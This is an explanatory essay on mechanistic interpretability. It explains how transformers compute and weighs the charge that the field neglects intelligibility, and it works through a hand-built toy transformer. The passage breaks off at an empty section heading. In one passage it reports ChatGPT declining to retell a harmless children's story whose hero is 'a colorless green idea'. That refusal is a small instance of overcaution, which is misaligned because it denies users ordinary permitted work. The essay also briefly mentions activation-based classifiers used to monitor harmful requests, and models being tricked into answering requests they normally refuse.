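# Whether Mechanistic Interpretability Neglects Intelligibility, and What Toy Models Contribute to Understanding Transformers

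## How a transformer computes, and what interpretability researchers look for in it

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that explains a neural network's behaviour by the causal workings of its internal parts. Researchers in the field today mostly study transformers, the type of network behind most large language models. They record or alter the numbers inside a trained network to try to work out which parts produce which behaviour, and how. Some critics object that this work catalogues parts but produces too few intelligible descriptions, meaning ones that let a person predict what the network will do without running the full calculation. Toy models, which are deliberately small or simplified systems, can help examine this objection because researchers can often check their understanding of a toy model against a known answer. For each toy model, they can ask whether a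 person can reason with the description and whether it is true of a network that was trained rather than designed.

### From a prompt to a prediction

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation in *Attention Is All You Need*. Their version had one stack of layers to encode the source sentence and a second stack, the decoder, to produce the translation. Many later language models keep only the decoder. A decoder transformer takes a piece of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, a word or word fragment from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-3, two older OpenAI language models, have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens.

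In *VISIT*, Katz and Belinkov (2023) ran the prompt "The capital of Japan is the city of" through GPT-2. The prompt splits into eight tokens, one per word. An embedding table converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers (12,288 in the largest GPT-3). The original transformer also adds a pattern of sine and cosine values to each vector to mark the token's position, so that word order can affect the result.

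From here on, each of the eight positions has its own running vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this the residual stream. Every layer computes something from the stream and adds the result back in, without replacing what was there. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, write the vector at position $i$ after layer $\ell$ as

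$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

where $a$ is the output of an attention layer and $m$ the output of an MLP layer (short for multilayer perceptron). GPT-3 repeats this pair 96 times. Since the final vector is a sum, a researcher can take it apart and see what each layer put in.

Attention is the only step that carries information from one position to another. Each attention layer contains several attention heads working in parallel. A head multiplies the vector at every position by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ for that position. To update position $i$, the head takes the dot product of its query with the key at each position $j$ up to and including $i$, a number that is large when the two vectors point in similar directions. A function called the softmax then turns these scores into weights:

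$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}{\sum_{j' \le i} \exp\left(q_i \cdot k_{j'} / \sqrt{d_k}\right)}$$

The weights on positions up to $i$ are positive and add up to one. For example, scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Vaswani and colleagues divided the scores by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in the key vector, because they suspected that the softmax's output would barely respond to changes in very large scores, leaving only small gradients for training. Positions after $i$ get a weight of zero, so a prediction can depend only on the text before it.

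The head adds up the value vectors in these proportions, $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, and a fourth matrix, the output matrix, converts the total into an update to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that this calculation has two separable parts. The queries and keys determine which positions the head copies from, while the value and output matrices determine what it copies and in what form.

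Katz and Belinkov followed the Japan prompt through one attention layer of GPT-2 with a technique called the logit lens. The technique applies the network's final conversion step, from vectors to token probabilities, to a vector from the middle of the calculation and lists the most probable tokens. Read this way, the probability of "Tokyo" rose from below 1% before the layer to 25% after it. One of the two heads with the largest outputs gave "Yamato" and other Japanese concepts, and the other gave "cities". A person can easily follow the story that the layer combines Japanese concepts with cities to get Tokyo. But Katz and Belinkov acknowledge that they used no causal techniques, so the story could fit these readings even if the process works in some other way.

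After attention comes the MLP layer, which transforms the vector at each position separately. In the original design its formula is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \max(0,\; xW_1 + b_1)\,W_2 + b_2$$

*Transformers for software engineers*, a post on the blog Made of Bugs, explains the formula one neuron at a time, which makes it easier to grasp. A neuron takes the dot product of the residual stream with its own input vector and passes the result through a simple non-linear function (the $\max$ above replaces negatives with zero). It then scales its own output vector by that number and adds it to the stream. Each neuron does very little, and the complexity comes from adding many of them together. GPT-3 has 49,152 neurons in each MLP layer and about 4.7 million altogether.

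After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector at the final position into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Another softmax turns the scores into probabilities, and in this example "Tokyo" should get the highest one. To produce longer text, the software picks a token, appends it to the prompt and runs the calculation again.

### Why the weights are not an explanation

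Anyone who has the network's weights, the learned numbers in all these matrices, can compute every intermediate value for any prompt. *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* (Quanta Magazine, 2025) compares this to having a perfect map of a person's brain and an electrode on every neuron, and observes that the numbers still are not an explanation. Running the network on one prompt shows very little about how it will answer another. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are roughly $4 \times 10^{37}$ possible eight-token prompts, far too many to learn the network's behaviour by trying them all.

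The interpretability researcher Chris Olah (2022) considers several ways around this problem, the curse of dimensionality, in his informal note *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*. A researcher could study only the neighbourhood of one input, but this explains little beyond that input. Olah once favoured restricting attention to realistic inputs, but he came to think that realistic images and texts still vary in far too many ways. Toy networks with small inputs can be fully understood, but in his view only because they avoid the problem. His own answer is to compare a network to ordinary software. A programmer can understand an unfamiliar program without trying every input, because the code is a finite description of what the program does on all of them. A network's weights are also a finite description, so researchers could understand the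 network in the same way if they learned to read its weights.

A comparison with software has shaped mechanistic interpretability from early on. Elhage and colleagues defined the field as the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations of transformers, much as a programmer might turn a compiled binary (the machine instructions that a computer runs) back into readable source code. In Olah's version, the weights correspond to the binary, the network's architecture to the processor, its internal values to memory, and a neuron or a direction to a variable. Just as a reader cannot interpret a line of code such as `y = x + 5` without knowing what `x` and `y` stand for, a researcher cannot interpret a weight without knowing what it connects. Olah concludes that the central task is decomposition, which means dividing a network's internal values into parts that a person can understand one at a time.

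The analogy depends on the assumption that a compact, readable program lies behind a language model's weights, which nobody has established. Reverse engineers know that a readable version of a binary once existed because a person wrote its source code. A language model's weights come from training, which repeatedly adjusts them to improve predictions of the next word, so whether such a program exists is an empirical question.

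Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability". It first appeared in the Circuits thread, a series of articles on image recognition that researchers at OpenAI began in 2020. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) report in *Mechanistic?* that he wanted to distinguish the work from saliency methods, which highlight the pixels that most affect a network's output. They find that "mechanistic" now has two technical senses and two cultural ones. The strict technical sense requires a causal account of how a network's internal representations turn input into output, while the looser one covers any inspection of a model's insides. Culturally, the word can refer to a community of researchers, many of whom came from AI safety, or to everyone who works on interpretability. A paper can therefore be called mechanistic without offering causal evidence.

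### Neurons, features, circuits and ablations

Weights stay fixed once training ends. An activation is a number, or a vector of numbers, that the network computes from its weights and a particular input. For example, the value vector that GPT-2 produces at "Japan" is an activation. The same weights would produce a different vector if "Norway" replaced "Japan".

The early work on neurons used InceptionV1, an image-recognition network. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) describe neurons in it that respond to curves of a particular orientation. They generated images that made these neurons respond as strongly as possible, and the images contained curves. When they rotated the curves in test images, one neuron's response faded and the response of the neuron for the next orientation grew. Another neuron responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs, which have no shared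 property. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. These neurons make connections hard to interpret, because if two connected neurons have five meanings each, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible relationships.

For this reason, many researchers treat the feature, rather than the neuron, as the basic unit. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, and researchers usually take it to be a direction in the space of activations. *A Comprehensive Mechanistic Interpretability Explainer & Glossary*, on the researcher Neel Nanda's website, gives the example of being the last token in the phrase "Eiffel Tower". A direction may correspond to one neuron or involve many. In the residual stream, the individual coordinates need not mean anything, because one could rotate the whole space and adjust the matrices to match without changing the model's behaviour.

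Olah finds it unsatisfactory to define a feature as "a meaningful, articulable property" because this rules out any feature that people cannot understand. He prefers to define features as whatever independent units a network's representation divides into, though he admits that this is fuzzier. The choice matters for the dispute over intelligibility because, under his preferred definition, a researcher could find all the features of a network and still be unable to say what some of them mean.

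A circuit is a set of connected parts of a network that together carry out an identifiable piece of its behaviour. In InceptionV1, simple curve detectors in one layer feed more sophisticated ones in the next through positive weights arranged in the shape of a curve. To test their interpretation of this circuit, Olah and colleagues built a replacement and set all its weights by hand. The replacement closely mimicked the original neurons, but the researchers did not understand the role of many smaller weights in the original.

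Ablation means removing or overwriting part of a network to see how its output changes. Geva and colleagues used it on GPT-2 and the larger GPT-J, with about 1,200 factual prompts for each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the model correctly completes with "Apple". When they blocked the final position from attending to the subject ("Beats Music") over a run of middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking the other words ("is owned by") cut it by 35% to 45%, and the drop was largest in earlier layers. They also set the outputs of MLP and attention layers to zero at the subject's last token to find where facts about the subject came from.

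In their account, early MLP layers add information about the company at the position of "Music", the relation "is owned by" passes to the final position, and attention heads in the upper layers then extract the matching attribute. They observed the extraction step in about 70% of predictions. This account is as easy to follow as the Tokyo story and has better support, because it rests partly on interventions. However, Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have ablated, or switched off, part of a model and seen other components take over its function. A small change in the output after ablation is therefore weak evidence that the missing part was doing nothing.

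### Four kinds of toy model

A researcher who proposes a circuit in a large language model has no known correct answer to check it against. Toy models provide one, but the four main kinds differ in what the researcher knows in advance.

A person can write the weights of a small transformer by hand, knowing from the start what algorithm it will run and what each weight is for. The hand-set curve detector is a similar example from image recognition, with the unusual advantage that it could be compared with a trained original.

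Writing weights by hand becomes laborious as the algorithm grows, but a compiler can do this instead. A researcher writes a short program in a restricted language, and the compiler translates its steps into attention heads and MLP layers. As with hand-written weights, the researcher knows from the start what the algorithm is and where each variable sits in the residual stream. This makes compiled networks useful for testing interpretability methods, because a researcher can apply a method to the weights and check whether it recovers the program. However, neither hand-written nor compiled weights can establish that training would ever reach the same solution.

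When a small network is trained on a simple task, the researcher knows the task completely and can list the correct output for every input, but has to discover which algorithm the network learned. A standard example is modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed third number. The "toy transformers" of Elhage and colleagues fit this description only partly. Their architecture was simple, with at most two layers and no MLP layers, but they were trained on language, which is not a simple task. Elhage and colleagues called the lack of MLP layers a major weakness of the work, and said they had so far had much less success in understanding those layers.

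The last kind is a simplified mathematical model of one phenomenon, and it may not process language at all. One such phenomenon is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. To study it, the researcher invents a list of features, decides how often each one occurs, and generates data accordingly to find out how a very small network stores them. The researcher therefore knows the features in advance, whereas nobody has such a list for a language model.

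## The charge that interpretability neglects intelligibility, and the replies

Much of the dispute depends on a fairly exact definition of intelligibility from the philosophy of science. De Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, wanted an account of understanding that would fit actual scientific practice, including that of scientists in different periods who disagreed about what makes a good explanation. They compare a scientific theory with an oracle that predicts every observation perfectly. As Chirimuuta reports in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience* (2020), they would not count the oracle as a theory, because scientists also want to grasp how the predictions come about and to get a feeling for what follows in a concrete situation.

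By their test, a theory is intelligible to a group of scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without doing exact calculations. The idea goes back to the physicist Werner Heisenberg. Chirimuuta illustrates it with a simple, roughly linear model of a neuron in the visual system. Anyone familiar with the model can tell that more light in the region that excites the neuron will produce a stronger response, though they would have to calculate how much stronger.

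Whether a theory passes de Regt's test for intelligibility depends on who is using it. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, the 2017 book in which he developed the account, no single quality makes theories intelligible. Physicists have at various times relied on mechanisms, pictures or metaphysical principles, depending on their skills. De Regt's short summary of his view, *Scientific Understanding and Epistemic Values*, describes theories as intelligible if scientists have the skills to use them fruitfully. A circuit diagram of a transformer could therefore be intelligible to someone comfortable with linear algebra and meaningless to a regulator. It could also become intelligible to more people as they learn to work with such diagrams. The reviewer adds that the test gives only a sufficient condition, so a theory that fails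 it might still be intelligible in some other way.

### Readable but false, faithful but unusable

Scientists often gain understanding from models that are unrealistic or even fictional, and de Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, concludes that understanding is a skill rather than a kind of knowledge. On this view, understanding is the ability to use a theory to predict how a system will behave, so the theory's intelligibility matters more than its truth.

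Wilkenfeld (2015), in *MUDdy understanding*, thinks this goes too far. Copernicus's original Sun-centred system predicted the planets' positions less accurately than the older, Earth-centred Ptolemaic system, which astronomers trained in it could also use with ease. If only skill in prediction counted, Ptolemaic astronomers would have understood better than Copernicans why planets sometimes appear to move backwards. Wilkenfeld finds this implausible. He proposes judging understanding on two independent scales, accuracy and intelligibility, and weighting them according to context. Intelligibility should dominate for somebody building a bridge, while accuracy matters more in a theoretical physics textbook.

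The equivalent of accuracy in mechanistic interpretability is faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes the computation that the network actually performs. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, distinguish this from a weaker property. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match too. If the network has activations $x_i$ at layer $i$, and the explanation implies the values $s_i$ there, the requirement is that

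$$s_i \approx x_i \quad \text{at every layer } i$$

for inputs from the distribution that the explanation is supposed to cover.

Suppose a network correctly adds up the whole numbers from 1 to $n$. It might add them one at a time, passing through 1, 3, 6 and 10 on the way, or it might multiply $n$ by $n+1$ and halve the result. Both methods give the same answer for every $n$, so checking outputs cannot show which one the network uses. A researcher has to look at the intermediate values.

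At the other extreme, a complete printout of a network's weights is as faithful as a description can be, but it is not intelligible. The neuroscientists Gao and Ganguli, whom Chirimuuta quotes, noted in 2015 that researchers also know an artificial network's learning rule and entire training history, yet still lack a meaningful understanding of how it works.

### The charge and three versions of it

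The charge against mechanistic interpretability combines three claims:

- To understand a network, a person needs a description that they can reason with.
- The field takes neurons, attention heads, circuits and activations as its units.
- A catalogue of such units, however complete, is not a description that a person can reason with.

If all three are true, researchers could identify every part of a language model without enabling people to predict what it will do. Critics seldom state the argument in this form, and each stresses a different part of it.

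One version of the charge comes from Benzon, who writes the blog New Savanna. He writes that he lost interest in mechanistic interpretability because it seemed to accumulate a mass of detail that did not add up to much. He gave Claude, Anthropic's language model, some of his observations of ChatGPT and asked how they related to the field. Claude's reply is the main text of the blog's post *Why Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Phenomenology* (2026). It compares the field to an attempt to understand a cathedral by studying limestone. A person could measure every stone and map every stress and still not know why the building has flying buttresses, because that depends on what the builders needed them to do.

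The essay recommends studying behaviour first, and uses Benzon's experiments as examples. Benzon gave ChatGPT a story about a princess who defeats a dragon by singing, and asked for new versions with different heroes. Little changed when the hero was a prince. When the hero was called XP-708-DQ, the kingdom became a galaxy and the dragon became an alien threat. ChatGPT declined to tell the story when the hero was "a colorless green idea". The essay argues that such patterns reveal several levels of narrative structure that circuit diagrams do not show, and that interpretability researchers should look for the circuits responsible.

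This is weak evidence for a claim about what circuit analysis can find. Benzon reports no attempt to look for these structures inside a model, and the levels are one reading of a chatbot's outputs. The advice about where to start is sensible, but some researchers already follow it. Geva and colleagues, for instance, began with a behaviour (completing factual prompts) and then blocked connections to find what produced it. Benzon's point is stronger as a complaint about scope, since completing a short factual sentence is a much narrower behaviour than retelling a story.

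In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Hendrycks and Hiscott regard modern AI models as complex systems, in which huge numbers of components interact through many weak connections. They think AI researchers should not expect to understand a model from its neurons up, just as meteorologists do not forecast the weather by following individual molecules.

Their main argument is about compression. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind is perhaps a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte, which is about a billion times smaller. If such a short account captured what the model does, they reason, engineers could probably have built a far smaller model in the first place. A less compressed summary of the core features is possible, but it would lose the long tail of edge cases in which no simple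 rule gives the right answer. A model needs much of its complexity for those cases, and the risks often arise there too.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also point to the field's record, citing a 2023 DeepMind study of Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. After months of intensive work, the researchers found a group of components that seemed to be involved in one specific task, but the components did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer a top-down approach called representation engineering, which looks for meaning in patterns of activity across many neurons and then strengthens or suppresses those patterns. They have used it, for example, to make models more honest.

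In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) make a narrower criticism. It concerns attempts to find out whether language models have anything like beliefs, desires or intentions by matching internal representations, feature directions or circuits to these everyday psychological categories. They argue that such methods are too fragile and risk addressing the field's central questions at the wrong level of analysis. They think researchers should instead test severely for the behavioural signs of such states in many realistic contexts, with mechanistic tools as one part of the inquiry. This is almost the opposite of Benzon's complaint about detail, because "The model believes that the user is a child" would be very readable, but Friedman and Duede doubt that it would remain accurate across contexts.

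### Whether the field is content with neurons and activations

The claim about units is the easiest part of the charge to answer, at least as a claim about what researchers want. Olah regards decomposition into understandable parts as the central task and as essential to the field's success. He writes that a program written as one giant function would be difficult to understand, but that trying to understand a program whose memory does not divide into meaningful variables "seems terrifying".

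Ayonrinde and Jaburi give a similar answer using three levels of analysis that the neuroscientist David Marr proposed in 1982. The computational level covers what a system computes and why, the algorithmic level covers the representations and steps it uses, and the implementation level covers how hardware carries them out. A neural network's matrix multiplications belong to the implementation level, and researchers already know essentially everything about them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations at the two higher levels. On this view, the comparison to studying limestone fairly describes reading raw weights, but not what researchers in the field hope to achieve.

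Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, argue that a mechanistic explanation need not be low-level. Biologists find mechanisms in ecosystems, organs, cells and molecules, often nested inside one another, and no level is more mechanistic than the others. They therefore think practitioners can safely dismiss the charge of reductionism, and they cite Hendrycks and Hiscott as one source of that charge.

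However, Williams and colleagues concede that neurons, parameters and attention heads often fail to correspond to meaningful functions, and they call the choice of better parts a core open problem. Some current methods produce more or fewer parts depending on the experimenter's settings, and researchers have no principled way to choose between the outcomes. Williams and colleagues doubt that every network has one true decomposition. They would judge a decomposition by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, which is close to de Regt's idea that a theory is intelligible if people can use it.

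Williams and colleagues also accept much of what Benzon, and Friedman and Duede, say about behaviour. Scientists usually discover a mechanism by first describing the phenomenon it produces, and Williams and colleagues think interpretability researchers have overlooked many ways of doing this. They recommend studying where a model behaves unexpectedly, how it breaks down and which errors would indicate a particular algorithm. These replies rebut the claim that the field is satisfied with neurons and activations, but they do not show that it has found anything reliably better.

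Even if each of GPT-3's 4.7 million neurons had a clear meaning and a one-line label, a person reading one label per second would need nearly eight weeks without a break to read them all. They would then know what every neuron responds to, but might still have little idea how the model answers a question.

### Getting from the parts to the whole

In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) agree that a collection of separate findings does not amount to understanding a system. They direct this criticism at explainable AI, a wider field that develops methods for explaining particular decisions to particular people. One method identifies the input features that mattered most to a classification, and another identifies what a person would have had to change to get a different result. Both can be useful, but they think no combination of these methods shows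 how the whole system works.

They see mechanistic interpretability as the remedy. They think researchers should study a model as biologists study an organism, by working out its functional organisation, meaning which components do what and how they work together. The components can be neurons, circuits or patterns spread over many neurons. The result would be what they call a holistic explanation, which captures the functional organisation of the entire model, typically in diagrams with accompanying text.

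Their best example is CLIP, an image model that learned to predict which text accompanied a picture on the internet. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified it as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests would not have revealed this weakness. A method that highlights the important part of the picture would have pointed to the label without explaining why CLIP relied on it. The researchers studied the model's insides and found neurons that respond both to images of a thing and to written words for it. Someone who knows about these neurons can expect other written labels to mislead CLIP too, without testing them.

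De Regt and Dieks ask for this kind of foresight, so a description in terms of neurons can be intelligible. The CLIP finding concerns one group of neurons, though, and is far from explaining the whole model. Kästner and Crook acknowledge that the full project could take far more time and labour than applying separate methods. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are more cautious about whether it must succeed. They point out that scientists do not generally know whether the laws of thermodynamics can be derived from particle physics, and that low-level explanations of networks may likewise be difficult or impossible to turn into higher-level ones.

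The compression argument is the strongest reason to think that a holistic explanation is out of reach. One reply is to stop requiring the explanation to be short. Olah warns that people often want a short explanation but should expect the work to be at least as hard as reverse-engineering a large, complicated program. Engineers can look up the part of an operating system they need and reason about it without keeping the whole system in mind. People could use a very long explanation of a language model in the same way if its parts were separate enough to consult one without reading the rest.

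Another reply is that an explanation does not have to replace the thing it explains. A paragraph on how thunderstorms form lets a person expect one on a hot, humid afternoon, but it cannot replace a weather simulation. Similarly, a short account of a model could let a person predict its general behaviour without reproducing every output. Hendrycks and Hiscott infer that a short explanation would imply a much smaller model, but this follows only if the explanation has to reproduce every output.

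Ayonrinde and Jaburi think compression and understanding are linked. People understand a set of observations when they can find regularities that let them describe it more briefly and predict new cases. For example, one equation and a starting point describe the positions of an idealised pendulum over time. A model that handles inputs that were not in its training data must have learned some regularities too, so there should be something to compress. They add that a short description is not enough, since a zip file is smaller than the original document but no easier to understand.

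None of this recovers the edge cases. Practitioners raised the same worry in *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, an online dialogue from when GPT-4 was the standard example of a strong model. Researchers can replace part of a model with their explanation of it and measure how much of the model's predictive performance survives. One participant roughly estimated that an explanation of GPT-4 that preserved less than about 98% of its performance, measured against a simple word-frequency baseline, would reduce it to the level of its predecessor, GPT-3.5. Such an explanation could score very high and still leave out whatever made GPT-4 more capable, or more dangerous. Another participant called the point compelling, but replied that the important differences between the two models were probably in a few crucial places, which researchers might be able to study directly.

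How much the lost cases matter depends on the purpose of the explanation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that interpreting a network requires choosing a level of precision, and that the right level depends on the task. A rough account may be enough for monitoring or steering a model, while a guarantee about a safety-critical system needs a much more exact one. The compression argument is therefore strong against anyone who promises both a short explanation and a guarantee, but weak against the more modest aim of predicting how a model will usually behave. It also counts against Hendrycks and Hiscott's own alternative, because a single pattern for honesty also drastically summarizes a model. They can reply that they do not need the summary to explain everything, because they want to control the model and measure the result.

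### The Principle of Explanatory Optimism

Length is not the only possible obstacle, since a model might also use concepts that people cannot grasp at all. Ayonrinde and Jaburi write $C_M$ for the set of concepts a machine uses and $C_H$ for the set a person understands. The concepts in $C_M$ but not in $C_H$ are unfamiliar, and a person could learn some of them with effort or a good explanation. Those that nobody could translate into human terms are what they call alien concepts:

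$$C_A \subset C_M \setminus C_H$$

If the set $C_A$ is large, or if the model's behaviour depends heavily on it, interpretability research may be unable to explain the model no matter how good its methods become.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's Principle of Explanatory Optimism is the conjecture that people can understand the important behaviour of a suitable class of intelligent systems. The strong version holds that they can understand everything important for that behaviour, given enough time, concise explanations and tools such as memory aids. The weak version claims this only for most of the important behaviour. Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave an exact definition of the class to future work.

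They also acknowledge that they do not argue for either version. The principle clarifies what critics and practitioners disagree about, but it gives critics no reason to change their minds. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the weak version as indispensable, and think a convincing case against it should lead researchers to reconsider the whole enterprise. Even if someone proved the weak version, the worry about edge cases would remain, because the behaviour people could not understand might include the rare failures they most wanted to foresee.

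Potts (2025) appeals to results instead in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a discussion document he wrote for a meeting organised by Anthropic and the interpretability company Goodfire. He says that researchers in the field are used to reactions ranging from scepticism to dismissal, even though the pace of innovation has been incredible and success stories are increasing fast. Three months earlier, Hendrycks and Hiscott had judged the returns "roughly nonexistent". The two sides differ partly over what counts as a success. The successes relevant to the charge about intelligibility are those like the CLIP case, where knowing the finding lets a person predict something about the model that they could not have predicted before. A method that only improves a model's score on a task does not answer the charge.

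### Putting usefulness first

Some practitioners question whether understanding should be researchers' main goal. Late in 2025, interpretability researchers at Google DeepMind set out a "pragmatic vision" for the field that puts usefulness first. According to AI Frontiers, researchers at the company had said in March 2025 they were giving lower priority to sparse autoencoders, their leading method for finding features.

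The earlier dialogue between practitioners shows the reasoning behind such a position. The more sceptical participant thought mechanistic interpretability was not yet useful and explained too little of what models do, but still called it a reasonable bet for some resources. They wanted a research programme to have either a clear argument for why it would eventually be useful or a task on which it could visibly improve. They wanted researchers to take a practical problem, such as why models can be tricked into answering requests they normally refuse, and compare interpretability with other ways of solving it. The more optimistic participant largely agreed about the present state of the field, but maintained that a method can be useful even when it explains only the gist of how a model does something.

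Supporters of this approach accept more of the charge than anyone else who replies to it. They do not claim that current descriptions let people reason about whole models, but they dispute that people need such descriptions to make models safer. If a classifier that reads a model's activations flagged harmful requests more reliably than any other method, it would be worth using even if nobody could say what it had detected.

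In de Regt and Dieks's terms, however, that classifier is an oracle. Its users can check its record on past requests, but they have no sense of when it will fail. A new kind of request might cause it to fail without warning, much as the paper label did with CLIP. Putting usefulness first is reasonable when researchers can test a method on cases like those it will meet in use. When they can't, they have less reason to trust a good score, and an intelligible account of why the method works becomes more valuable.

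### When a readable story is wrong

Practitioners also have a reason to distrust the demand for intelligibility itself, because people can easily find a convincing story that is false. The standard warning is *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a 2021 paper by Bolukbasi and colleagues about an influential early language model. Hendrycks and Hiscott describe the experiment in their list of the field's disappointments. The researchers picked a single neuron and searched a dataset for the sentences that activated it most strongly. These sentences shared a compelling pattern, and it would have been natural to name the neuron after it. When the researchers repeated the search in a different dataset, the neuron responded most strongly to quite different kinds of sentences.

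The neuron was the same in both searches. A search for the strongest activations can only return sentences from the dataset, so the pattern a reader notices depends on the dataset as well as the neuron. Each description would have passed a casual test of intelligibility, because a person could have used it to predict which other sentences in the same dataset would activate the neuron. They would have discovered the mistake only by looking at sentences from outside that dataset.

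Readers' habits make this kind of error more likely. Hendrycks and Hiscott quote the psychologist Bob Rehder, who observes that searching for an explanation leads people to look for general patterns and may cause them to overlook exceptions. They also mention saliency maps for image classifiers, which often look convincing. One study found that these maps barely changed when researchers randomized some of the model's layers, so the maps cannot have been showing what the model learned.

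A label can also be correct and still leave out most of what a neuron does. In the practitioners' dialogue, one participant cited a neuron that is active on French text as evidence that models have real, understandable structure. Another replied that the neuron might do something inexplicable, but only when the text is French. Models contain several such neurons, which cannot all be doing the same job, so the label "French" probably misses what each one contributes. The first participant agreed that the neuron's role was likely subtler than detecting French, but still took the neuron as evidence that the model has more structure than a random network.

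Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt a higher standard for saying that activations represent a property, using three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. The activations must carry information about the property, so that a researcher can predict one from the other. The model must use that information, so that its performance suffers when the researcher removes it. It must also be possible to make the model misrepresent the property. For instance, inserting the activations for French into a run on English text should make the model more likely to treat the text as French. A list of the sentences that most strongly activate a neuron is evidence only for the first condition, and the BERT result shows that it can be poor evidence even for that.

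## Transformers with weights written by hand

A researcher needs experiments to support a claim that some activations in a trained network represent French. In a hand-built model, a person or a compiler sets the weights without training, and the builder decides in advance what each number will represent. Hand-built models can therefore show what a complete explanation of a transformer looks like, and whether having one lets a person predict what the model will do.

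### Continuing "aabaab"

Suppose a transformer has to continue the repeating text "aabaab...". The last two tokens determine the next one, since "b" follows "aa" and "a" follows "ab" or "ba". One attention head can apply this rule by averaging over the last two positions. If each "a" counts as 1 and each "b" as 0, the average is 1 after "aa" and 0.5 after "ab" or "ba".

A model that reads up to five tokens can do this with seven numbers at each position. The first five mark the position, with a 1 in the matching slot and 0 in the others. The sixth is 1 if the token is "a" and 0 otherwise. The seventh starts at 0 and will hold the head's output. The fourth token of "aabaa" becomes (0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0).

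The key matrix copies the five position numbers. The query matrix puts a large number in the slots for the current position and the one before it, so that these two positions get a scaled score of 20 and all the others get 0. After the softmax, each of the two has a weight of almost exactly 0.5, and the others have about a billionth each. The value matrix copies the indicator, and the output matrix writes the average, $m$, into the seventh slot. The last step gives "a" a score of 0 and "b" a score of

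$$s_b = 40m - 30$$

This is 10 when the average is 1 and −10 when it is 0.5. A lead of 10 corresponds to a probability of about 99.995%. The full calculation for "aabaa" is:

| Position | Token | Embedding | Attention weights on positions 1 to 5 | Average | Scores for "a" and "b" | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | a | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 and 10 | b |
| 2 | a | 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0 | 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 | 1 | 0 and 10 | b |
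| 3 | b | 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0 and −10 | a |
| 4 | a | 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0 and −10 | a |
| 5 | a | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0 and 10 | b |

The first row is a guess, since a single "a" could come from either of two places in the cycle.

A person who knows the rule can predict what the model will do with text that breaks the pattern. After "bbbbb" the average is 0, so the model outputs "a". The last two tokens are then "ba", which gives another "a". Then "aa" gives "b", and the model is back in the cycle.

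In *I made a transformer by hand (no training!)*, Vogel built a working model for the same sequence in an evening. It follows GPT-2's design, with one attention head and eight numbers per position. Vogel counts "a" as 1 and "b" as −1, so the average is 1 after "aa" and 0 after "ab" or "ba", but the rule is the same. The model got all 27 predictions right on a string of repeated "aab" and continued "bbbbb" with "aabaabaaba", as the rule implies.

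After "aabaa", Vogel's model gives "b" a score of 1,024 and "a" a score of 1. The 1 comes from the residual stream, which still contains the embedding of the last token. Vogel reuses the embedding table to produce the output scores, so the last token always slightly raises its own score. Multiplying the head's output by 1,024 makes this effect negligible.

The model is clear partly because Vogel left out some of GPT-2's components. These include the MLP layers, which this task does not need, and layer normalization, which rescales the vector at each position and would have turned the 1s and 0s into numbers like 1.73 and −0.58. An earlier version of the post swapped the roles of the queries and keys. The two versions have different weights but follow the same rule, so even in this model the behaviour does not determine the weights.

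Vogel estimates that the model needs about 4,000 arithmetic operations to predict one token, while a hand-written machine-code program for the same task needs eight instructions. The rule, stated in words, is about as short as that program. Hendrycks and Hiscott doubt that anyone can compress an advanced model this way, but this model is easy to compress because its task has no edge cases.

### Weights written as grammar rules

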